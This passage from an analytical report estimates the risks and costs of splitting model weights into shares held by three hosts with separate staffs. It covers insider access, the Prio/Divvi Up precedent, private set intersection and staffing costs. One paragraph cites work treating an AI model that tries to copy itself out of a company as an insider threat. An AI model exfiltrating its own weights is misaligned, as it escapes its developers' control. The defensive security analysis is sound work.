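- people who handle backups, old disks and crash reports, which can contain parts of a server's memory
- technicians, guards and cleaners who can reach the machines without an escort
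- suppliers' staff who log in remotely to fix faults
- the owner's own staff, if they have accounts at the hosts.

An owner might insist that three hosts hire separate people but overlook its own staff. If one team from the owner installs software at all three hosts, anyone on that team could collect every share.

Software can also have an administrator's access. Thiergart and colleagues treat an AI model that tries to copy itself out of a company as a distinct kind of insider threat. If hosts A and B both let the same AI model administer their servers, they share an insider even though no person works at both. An owner could ask each host to list its AI agents and their permissions as well as its staff.

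A host can shorten its list by supervising people instead of trusting them. At IANA, contractors who haven't passed its background checks can enter secure areas only if a trusted person escorts and directly supervises them. An escorted technician might not need to be on the list if the escort understands the work well enough to notice a theft.

### Statistics split between two organisations

The closest working precedent splits statistics instead of model weights. Prio lets two organisations add up figures from many people without either seeing any individual's figure. Dan Boneh and Henry Corrigan-Gibbs invented it at Stanford University in 2017. Apple and Google's *Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics (ENPA)* (2021) describes how US health authorities could use Prio to count the COVID-19 exposure warnings on people's phones.

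Suppose three phones have 1, 0 and 1 warnings to report, and each splits its number into two shares that add up to it after wrapping at 100. The phones send 62, 17 and 45 to the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the non-profit behind the certificate authority Let's Encrypt, and 39, 83 and 56 to the US National Cancer Institute. ISRG adds its shares and gets 24 after wrapping, and the institute gets 78. The MITRE Corporation, which runs research centres for the US government, adds the two totals to get 102, which wraps to 2, the correct number of warnings, without anyone having seen any one phone's answer.

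Before splitting its answers, a phone randomly flipped about one in 3,000 of them. The flips helped protect individuals when the health authority published or studied the totals, but they would have hidden almost nothing from someone with both shares. People's privacy therefore depended on the two servers staying separate.

Apple and Google wrote that the system required independent parties and "assumes that those parties will not collude". *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics* (Geoghegan, 2022), an account of running the system, defines non-collusion as no single organisation controlling both servers. The partners also put the servers on different clouds, Amazon's and Google's, so that nobody could reassemble the shares. This stops one cloud company's staff from reading both servers, but it doesn't stop an engineer with an account on each. Neither Geoghegan nor Apple and Google mention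 any check for such a person.

Both servers also ran software that ISRG wrote, and phones learned both servers' encryption keys from certificates that Apple issued. Someone able to issue false certificates and collect the phones' reports could have read both shares.

The partners began turning the system off after the US public health emergency ended in May 2023, according to ISRG's *prio-server* page. ISRG now offers a general service called Divvi Up, in which it runs one server and the customer runs the other. Divvi Up's *Bringing Privacy-respecting Telemetry to Human Rights Defenders* describes this arrangement with Horizontal, an organisation that makes software for activists. Mozilla, another customer, uses Divvi Up to collect measurements from its Firefox browser.

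In *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here*, Jones and Geoghegan (2026) write that Divvi Up has processed more than 4.5 billion reports in over three years. They say the hardest obstacle was finding an independent organisation willing to run the second server. They trust the arrangement because the operators have separate infrastructure, incentives and oversight, but they do not mention separate staff. Mozilla's *Built for Privacy* (2023) similarly says that Mozilla needed an independent, trustworthy partner, and refers to ISRG's reputation.

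Outsiders can check some of this. Mozilla's *Firefox service providers and partners* lists both ISRG and Amazon Web Services, which hosts some of Mozilla's systems. Anyone worried about a shared cloud could ask ISRG whether its server also runs at Amazon. But the list names companies, so it would not help identify an engineer who works for both operators.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing one for services like Divvi Up. A draft (IETF, 2024) advises operators to avoid "common dependencies that would enable a single vendor to reassemble measurements". Its example is a cloud company that stores both sets of shares, but the wording would also cover a maintenance firm with access to both servers. It would not clearly cover an individual with two jobs. The advice is also informal, because "should" is in lower case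 and IETF authors capitalise the word in formal recommendations. Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues (2026) were still revising the standard in July 2026, when they published draft number 19 of *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement*.

Divvi Up shows that two organisations can compute on split data for years and at large scale, but it is weaker evidence about model weights. Jones and Geoghegan explain that their system is fast because it computes only a few things, such as sums and counts, and that general-purpose methods would be far too inefficient for the volume of data. Running a language model on shares needs those general-purpose methods. Divvi Up's data is also less tempting to steal than model weights, since few people would bribe two engineers to learn how one Firefox user's browser behaved. Even a perfect record would therefore be little evidence of how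 staff would behave if the shares were worth billions of dollars.

Geoghegan also describes a problem that could lead hosts to share staff. In the COVID-19 system, a corrupted intermediate result looked exactly like a valid one, by design. Finding a fault meant coordinating tests across at least three organisations, which had no common release process or calendar. With weight shares, the quickest way to find a fault might be to let one engineer look at two hosts' servers. Hosts could avoid this by reproducing the fault with a worthless model of the same size, which anyone may inspect.

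### A procedure for three hosts

An owner who wants more than a promise of independence could combine the payment industry's custodian rules, IANA's identity checks and the requirements of Thiergart and colleagues. The owner would also need a comparison between companies.

1. **Define the roles.** Each host lists every job that gives access to its share. It reviews the list every year and whenever a job changes, which is how often Thiergart and colleagues want companies to review the sensitivity of each position.
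2. **Bind the subcontractors.** The owner's contract forbids anyone with access at one host from having access at another. The host puts the same clause into its suppliers' contracts, and they put it into theirs. Thiergart and colleagues advise checking as far as suppliers' suppliers and beyond.
3. **Verify identities.** Each person shows a passport or similar document to the host's security staff in person, as IANA requires. The host records the person's date of birth, employer and manager as well as their name.
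4. **Compare the lists.** The hosts or an auditor look for matches before anyone gets access.
5. **Repeat the comparison.** A host submits every new name before granting access. Anyone already on a list must report a new job before starting it.
6. **Audit.** The same auditor visits all three hosts and compares each list with door logs, user accounts and suppliers' invoices. The auditor has no access to the shares. IANA has a similar rule, which bars audit staff from the groups that control the root key.

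Comparing staff names only once a year would leave too much time for a theft. If Ana started work at host B the day after a comparison, she could have access to two shares for almost a year. A limit on outgoing data that slowed the copying to 12 days would not stop her. Comparing names before granting access closes this gap for people who join openly.

For the root zone, ICANN and Verisign have separate auditors, even though a written rule keeps their key staff apart. A single auditor for every host of weight shares can spot a contractor who invoices two hosts, but could also hide an overlap at all of them, so the owner should change auditors from time to time.

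### Comparing lists without exchanging them

Rival hosts may refuse to give each other the names of their best engineers, and an auditor with all the names would have a list of people an attacker might threaten. A method called private set intersection lets two hosts find the names they have in common without revealing the others.

If the hosts scrambled each name with a public formula before exchanging lists, Host B could scramble the names of everyone in a professional directory and see which results appeared on A's list. The hosts therefore need to add secrets of their own. One common method works as follows, with a dial of 23 to keep the numbers small.

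1. The hosts agree on a public formula that turns a person's details into a number. Ana works at both hosts, and her details become 4 at each.
2. Host A chooses the secret number 3, and host B chooses 5.
3. Host A raises Ana's 4 to the power of 3 and gets 64, which wraps to 18. It sends 18 to B, which raises it to the power of 5 and gets 3 after wrapping.
4. Host B raises Ana's 4 to the power of 5, gets 12 after wrapping and sends it to A. Host A raises 12 to the power of 3 and also gets 3.
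5. The hosts compare their final numbers. Ana's match because both hosts have calculated 4 to the power of 15.

Ben works only at host A, where his details become 9. Host A uses its secret to turn 9 into 16 and sends 16 to host B. B turns 16 into 6, which matches no number from B's own list. With a dial of realistic size, B could not work back from 16 to Ben without knowing A's secret. Three hosts would repeat the process for each pair.

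Each host still learns how many names the other has entered. A host could also cheat by entering people it doesn't employ, to find out whether they work for its rival, or by leaving Ana off its own list. The method compares the lists accurately but can't be used to check whether they are true. An auditor could check each list beforehand and sign the entries, but would then see the names. The owner could limit this risk by having a different person check each host's list.

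The choice of details matters too. If the hosts compare full names and passport numbers, they will miss Ana if she has changed her name on marrying or holds two passports. Comparing only dates of birth would catch her either way, but would also produce some false alarms. Two hosts with 150 people each have 22,500 possible pairs. If their birthdays are spread evenly over 40 years, or about 14,600 dates, one or two pairs will match by chance. Three hosts would have about five such pairs, and probably a few more because ages cluster, but an auditor could compare five pairs of photographs in an afternoon.

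### Whom the comparison misses

Even when an accurate comparison finds no name on both staff lists, a thief may still have a way to reach both shares.

| Gap | Why the comparison misses it | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor under another name | The details differ | In-person identity checks and comparison of photographs |
| Common manager | The manager has no access of their own | Compare employers and managers too |
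| Former employee | The host has removed the name | Keep names until the owner issues new shares |
| Forgotten account | The host never listed its user | Build the list from actual permissions |
| Relative or close friend | They are two different people | Ask about connections in interviews |

False names are a real danger. North Korean IT workers have obtained remote jobs at Western companies by using other people's identities. This is harder for someone who has to appear in person with a passport, especially at two hosts that compare photographs. Fingerprints would be more reliable but more intrusive, and some places restrict their use. Illinois, for example, requires a company to get written consent before collecting them.

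Former staff are easier to deal with. If Ana copied host A's share before leaving and then joined host B, a comparison of current staff would miss the overlap. Limits on later employment, like those in the SL5 draft, might keep her from taking the job, but most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor are unenforceable in California. Host B could instead hire Ana and give her work that doesn't involve its share.

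Issuing new shares, as Shamir proposed, would let Ana do any job. With additive sharing, host A can add a random number to each part of its share while host B subtracts the same number from the matching part of its own, which leaves the total unchanged. If the hosts did this every month and erased the old shares, including backups, they would need to keep a former employee's name on the list for a month at most. They would have to erase the backups because Ana could combine her copy with one from the same period.

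Privacy law affects how hosts can compare staff records. In its guidance on insider threats, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, NIST warns that using personnel records could raise significant privacy concerns and recommends involving lawyers. In the European Union, a host would need a lawful reason to process its staff's details, and regulators seldom accept employees' consent as that reason because employees may feel unable to refuse. Private set intersection keeps most names secret but reveals the most sensitive fact, that Ana has a second job. Her employer might be angry even if she has an innocent explanation. The hosts could arrange for only the auditor to learn about a match, and for the auditor to speak to Ana before telling either host.

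### The odds with 450 people

To estimate roughly how much a successful comparison would help, suppose three hosts each have 150 privileged people, a thief needs all three shares, and one person in 1,000 would steal a share given the chance. Suppose also that whether one person would steal is independent of whether anyone else would.

The chance that everyone at a host is honest is 0.999¹⁵⁰, or 86.1%, so the chance that at least one person is dishonest is 13.9%. If one person can copy a host's share alone, the chance that all three hosts are exposed is 0.139³, or about 0.27%. If copying a share takes two people, a host is exposed only when at least two of its people are dishonest. The chance of that is about 1.01% for one host and about one in a million for all three.

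Suppose that ten contractors have access at all three hosts, in addition to each host's own 150 people. If one person is enough to take a host's share, a single dishonest contractor can take the whole model. The chance that at least one of the ten is dishonest is about 1%, which is almost four times the risk without the contractors.

If each host requires two people, two dishonest contractors can take the model. Ten contractors form 45 possible pairs, and the chance that both members of a given pair are dishonest is one in a million, so the chance of a theft this way is about 45 in a million. One dishonest contractor could also work with a different dishonest employee at each host, which adds another 27 in a million and brings the total to about 72 in a million.

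| People with access at all three hosts | Chance of exposure if one person per host is enough, per million | Chance if two are needed at each host, per million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,700 | 1 |
| One contractor whom the comparison missed | 3,700 | 3.7 |
| Ten contractors | 12,600 | 73 |

Removing the ten contractors cuts the risk by a factor of about five if one person per host is enough, and by a factor of about 70 if two are needed. Requiring two people while keeping the contractors cuts it by a factor of about 170. An owner who can get only one of these should therefore ask for two-person control. If the owner gets both, a comparison that catches nine of the ten contractors gives almost all the benefit of one that catches all ten.

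Reducing the number of privileged people also helps. With 15 people at each host instead of 150, and none in common, the chance of exposure falls from 2,700 in a million to about 3.3 in a million, even if each person can act alone. But shared staff matter more when each host has fewer privileged people. If the same ten contractors remained, the chance would still be about 1%.

The threshold also has a large effect. If any two of the three shares were enough, the chance of exposure without common staff would rise from 0.27% to 5.3% if people can act alone, and from 1 in a million to about 306 in a million if two must act together.

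These results depend on how many people are dishonest, which nobody knows. Separate staffs cannot make up for careless hiring. If one person in 100 were dishonest instead of one in 1,000, the chance of exposure, even with no common staff, would be 47% with one person per host and 8.7% with two.

The figures also understate how dangerous the contractors are compared with employees, because three dishonest employees at different hosts would have to find each other. If only one such group in ten managed it, the 0.27% would fall to 0.027%. The 1% would stay the same, because a dishonest contractor with access to every host can act alone.

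### What a host can guarantee

Nobody can prove that two companies have no one in common the way Shamir could prove that one share reveals nothing about a secret, because the proof would have to rule out every hidden job, false name and forgotten account. A host can give a contractual warranty, but this only entitles the owner to compensation after a theft. An auditor can sign a statement that, on a particular day, nobody on one host's checked list matched anybody on another's.

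That statement may be enough for many owners. Most overlaps probably arise by accident, when a maintenance firm wins a second contract or an engineer changes jobs, and the people involved have little reason to hide, so the procedure would find them. It would also require each host to work out who has access, which the NSA could not do in 2013. In the example with two-person control, missing one contractor raises the risk only from 1 in a million to 3.7 in a million.

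The argument against relying on this procedure is that the people it misses are not a random sample. Someone planning a theft will look for a route that doesn't appear on a list. A foreign intelligence service could recruit different people at each of the three hosts, none of whom need know about the others, and collect the shares itself. Comparing the hosts' staff would then reveal no overlap. The recruits would in effect have a common manager outside all three companies, so multiplying their individual chances of dishonesty would give far too low a probability of theft.

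Dauterman and colleagues propose secure hardware that reports which code it is running. Its protection depends less on who the staff are. If the approved code never reveals a share and the hardware encrypts its memory, an ordinary administrator has no readable share to copy. Dauterman and colleagues recommend using hardware from different makers so that one flaw does not expose every server, though a large system has more servers than there are makers. They also admit that a developer who can issue updates could hide a back door in one. An owner could forbid updates, but then nobody could fix a security flaw.

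Audited lists and two-person control together are probably a reasonable basis for trusting three hosts when the threat is accidental overlap or ordinary criminals. To protect against a state that can place its own people at each host, an owner would need to ensure that even a dishonest administrator could not read the share.

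## What separate staffs would cost

In the United States, three hosts that kept two people on duty in each role at all hours and shared no staff would need about 90 people, at a cost of roughly $12.5 million a year. These estimates use national averages and a few assumptions, and the cost for a real group of hosts could be quite different.

### Ninety people

A post staffed day and night takes 168 hours a week. Soon's *How many people does one 24/7 post need?*, a guide from a scheduling company, puts the requirement at 4.47 people per post in the United States. Soon assumes that after holidays and sick leave, an employee is available for about 1,961 of the year's 8,766 hours. In practice, each post therefore needs five people, and the total grows quickly:

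- One post at one host takes 5 people.
- Two people on duty together take 10.
- Three hosts with no staff in common take 30.
- Three separate roles at each host take 90.

The three roles are technicians who handle the machines, administrators who run the software, and security staff who grant access and look for misuse. ICANN needs as few as 35 people for the root key, partly because it rarely uses the key.

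The estimate is probably low, partly because it leaves out guards. Thiergart and colleagues want someone to respond to an alarm within five minutes wherever protected material is exposed, as a readable share on a running server would be. A post in France also takes 6.15 people because of differences in working hours and leave, so a French host with the same six posts would need about ten more people than an American one.

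Some methods of computing on shares also involve another party. In *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), two servers compute on split data, and a dealer supplies fresh random numbers to mask the data in every run. If such a system also hid the weights, someone with access to the dealer and one server could subtract the masks and read the weights. An independent dealer would therefore need a separate staff, adding about 30 people and $4.2 million a year. The owner could act as the dealer, since it already has the weights, but it would have to keep supplying random numbers for as long as the model ran.

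### Less than three hours of computing

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts* lists median US pay in 2025 as $129,180 for information security analysts, $99,130 for systems administrators and $62,890 for computer support specialists, the closest match for the technicians. Thirty of each would together earn about $8.7 million a year. Wages are 70% of what private employers spend on staff and benefits are the rest, according to the bureau's *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026), so employing all 90 people would cost about $12.5 million a year.

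The salary figures leave out overtime and extra pay for night shifts, according to the bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), so round-the-clock posts would probably cost more. But even if all 90 people earned $199,850, which only the top tenth of security analysts exceed, the total would be about $26 million.

Two-person cover and separation each account for about half of the $12.5 million. Without separation, each host would still need technicians on site, but one team of administrators and one security team could serve all three hosts remotely.

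| Arrangement | People | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| One person per post, remote teams shared | 25 | $3.0 million |
| Two people per post, remote teams shared | 50 | $6.0 million |
| One person per post, separate staffs | 45 | $6.2 million |
| Two people per post, separate staffs | 90 | $12.5 million |

Adding either safeguard to the cheapest arrangement costs about $3 million. Two-person control reduces the risk much more, so an owner who can afford only one should choose it.

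These sums are tiny beside the cost of running a frontier AI company. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Sacra, an investment research firm, calculates that the quarter's revenue was 1.72 times spending on compute and infrastructure, which implies that Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on them. At that rate, $12.5 million pays for less than three hours. This comparison understates the relative cost of separate staffs, because the $9.9 billion covers more than serving customers. But *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) reports that a single contract for computing capacity from xAI costs $1.25 billion a month, and $12.5 million would pay for about seven hours of that.

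Computing on shares would cost much more than the staff. *Federated Inference* (2026) measured delays roughly 50 to 200 times as long as normal on small neural networks, even without network traffic. If the server bill rose 50-fold, a model that normally costs $1 million a year to run would cost $50 million, and the 90 people would add another quarter. For a model this small, the owner would probably need hosts that spread their staff costs over several customers.

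### Waiting for a host or a second person

A model that needs all three hosts stops whenever any of them goes down. A host that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 9 hours a year. If three such hosts fail independently, all three are up 99.7% of the time (0.999³), so the model's expected downtime is about 26 hours a year.

For a large company, the extra 17.5 hours could cost more than the staff. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was almost $17 billion, which is about $7.7 million an hour. If all of its services had depended on three hosts in this way, the extra downtime could have cost up to $134 million a year in sales. The true loss would be smaller because many customers would come back later.

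If any two of the three hosts were enough, expected downtime would fall to under two minutes a year, provided the computation could carry on without the third. But collusion would be easier, as with a spare key in the cryptographers' election.

Two-person control can also make each outage longer. Suppose each host has 12 faults a year that someone must fix before the model can run again. If finding a second person adds 15 minutes each time, the three hosts lose another 9 hours a year. If the second person has to drive in from home and this adds an hour each time, the total is 36 hours. At Anthropic's rate of revenue, those 36 hours could be worth up to $276 million, while keeping a second person on duty in every post adds only about $6.2 million to the cost of separate staffs. A large company should therefore pay to keep a second person on duty.

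The 15 minutes and the hour are assumptions, since companies rarely publish how long their engineers wait for approval or how often they bypass it in an emergency. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review of security standards for sites that train AI models, notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about containing and recovering from an attack. A manager with an idle data centre and only one available engineer may bypass the two-person rule to avoid that cost.

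In guidance that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, NIST tells organisations to consider the risks of requiring two approvals when safety depends on an immediate response. A host should let one person act in a fire. For other emergencies, it could keep a sealed credential that lets one person in but sets off an alarm. This exception is safer with split weights than with a complete model, because someone alone at one host can copy only one share. The hosts can then issue new shares before anyone can get the others. This works only if nobody uses emergency access at two hosts before the hosts replace the shares.

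### Vetting, specialists and hiring

Hosts might wait a long time for new staff if they relied on government clearances instead of weaker private vetting. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, gives the following average clearance times for US defence contractors in the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year.

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
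| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives a lower figure, an average of 57 days for Top Secret investigations in the previous quarter. But that average excludes the slowest tenth of cases and the time taken to decide whether to grant the clearance, which is longer than the investigation. A host that planned around 57 days could be short of staff for another six months. The data may also be unreliable. GAO, the US government's audit office, cites a 2023 review that found several intelligence organisations had not accurately recorded how long their clearances took.

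If 15% of the 90 staff left each year, the hosts would have to replace 13 or 14 people annually. With a 243-day wait for clearance, about nine replacements would be waiting at any time, on average. Paying these nine extra people while they wait would cost about $1.2 million a year. The hosts could also let newcomers start before they are cleared, which Thiergart and colleagues allow if other controls compensate, but supervising them would take up cleared staff's time.

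Vetting continues after someone starts work. ClearanceJobs reports that the US government continuously monitors about 984,000 people in industry, and that employers can't reliably predict how long an alert will take to resolve. An open alert can stop someone from moving to a new contract. If a host suspended one of the ten people who cover a role, the other nine could just about fill the shifts, but a second suspension would leave gaps. The host could not borrow someone from another host, the way a company with several sites can move staff between them.

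Hosts with separate staffs also cannot share specialists. Suppose three hosts each need an expert in a particular cooling system for 40 days a year. One expert could serve all three in 120 days. With separate staffs, the owner would need three experts, each busy for 40 days, and two-person control could raise the number to six. Ordinary security analysts should be easier to find, since the United States had 192,900 in 2025, but only a few people may understand a new AI chip.

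For rare faults, a specialist could advise by telephone, work on an identical machine that has never contained a share, or visit with a competent escort. If the specialist needs unescorted access at more than one host, the hosts can issue new shares and erase the old ones between visits. These methods reduce the number of specialists the hosts need, but each one slows repairs.

Hosts that replace their shares every month can also hire each other's engineers, as long as a new hire stays away from the share for up to a month. If the host had no other work for the engineer during that time, the wait would cost it up to about $15,000, a month's pay and benefits for a typical security analyst. This is much cheaper than a permanent ban, and fairer to the engineer.

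The owner also has less choice of hosts, because two cloud companies that use the same maintenance firm may not qualify as a pair. If one host drops out, the owner may need to rent a replacement at short notice. Anthropic had $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, and Rijo quotes its filing as saying that such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts.

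### Cheaper arrangements

An owner could apply the strictest rules only where they matter most. The table keeps the pay and staffing assumptions used for the full arrangement.

| Arrangement | People | Cost per year | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people in every role, separate staffs | 90 | $12.5 million | – |
| Two people only for actions that expose a share | 60 | $9.0 million | A constant second pair of eyes |
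| One security team shared by all hosts | 70 | $8.8 million | Independent monitoring |
| Two people and separate staffs for administrators, with single cover and a shared security team otherwise | 50 | $6.5 million | Both |

In the 60-person arrangement, each role has one person on duty, and each host has one more person who can approve risky actions at any hour. An administrator could restart a server alone but would need approval to copy its memory, change its software or restore a backup. Most repairs would therefore need only one person. However, somebody has to decide in advance which actions are risky, including some that look harmless, such as sending a crash report. The arrangement also leaves technicians alone with the machines, where they might attach a device that copies data. Thiergart and colleagues' rule that two people must always be present would not allow this.

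The 70-person arrangement makes sense if the security staff cannot read a share. They could watch logs from all three hosts and might notice a pattern that separate teams would miss. But if they can also grant access, any one of them could give an accomplice an account at every host. Even without that power, a corrupt analyst could ignore alarms from all three hosts instead of one. Each host's own administrators would need to keep the power to grant access, and preferably someone else would review a sample of the alarms.

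The 50-person arrangement concentrates on separating administrators, because technicians pose less of a risk if every disk is encrypted and the machines resist tampering. It costs about half as much as the full version and still prevents a lone administrator from taking a share. Its weakness is that the owner must be right about what technicians and security staff can do. If a maintenance firm supplied technicians to all three hosts and one found a way to read memory, separating the administrators would make no difference.

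Automation can go further by removing human access altogether. A host could run only approved software, allow nobody to log in, and wipe and replace any server that fails. Engineers could not examine a faulty machine while it was running, so unusual faults would take longer to fix. The people who write and approve the automation would become the privileged staff, so hosts could not share them either.

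Hardware that encrypts a server's memory would also keep administrators out. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* cites benchmarks in which running software inside such hardware added less than 7% overhead, far less than computing on shares does. An owner could then run a complete model on one host's machines, but would have to trust the hardware to withstand attacks by a host with physical access.

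Even 7% is expensive for a large company. On a contract of $1.25 billion a month, it would come to about $1 billion a year, more than 80 times the estimated cost of the 90 people. The two costs are equal when an owner spends about $180 million a year on computing. An owner that spends less might save money by relying more on hardware and less on people, though it would still need technicians to repair the machines. An owner that spends more has little financial reason to employ fewer custodians, and the stronger arguments for a smaller staff are that repairs are quicker and fewer people need vetting.
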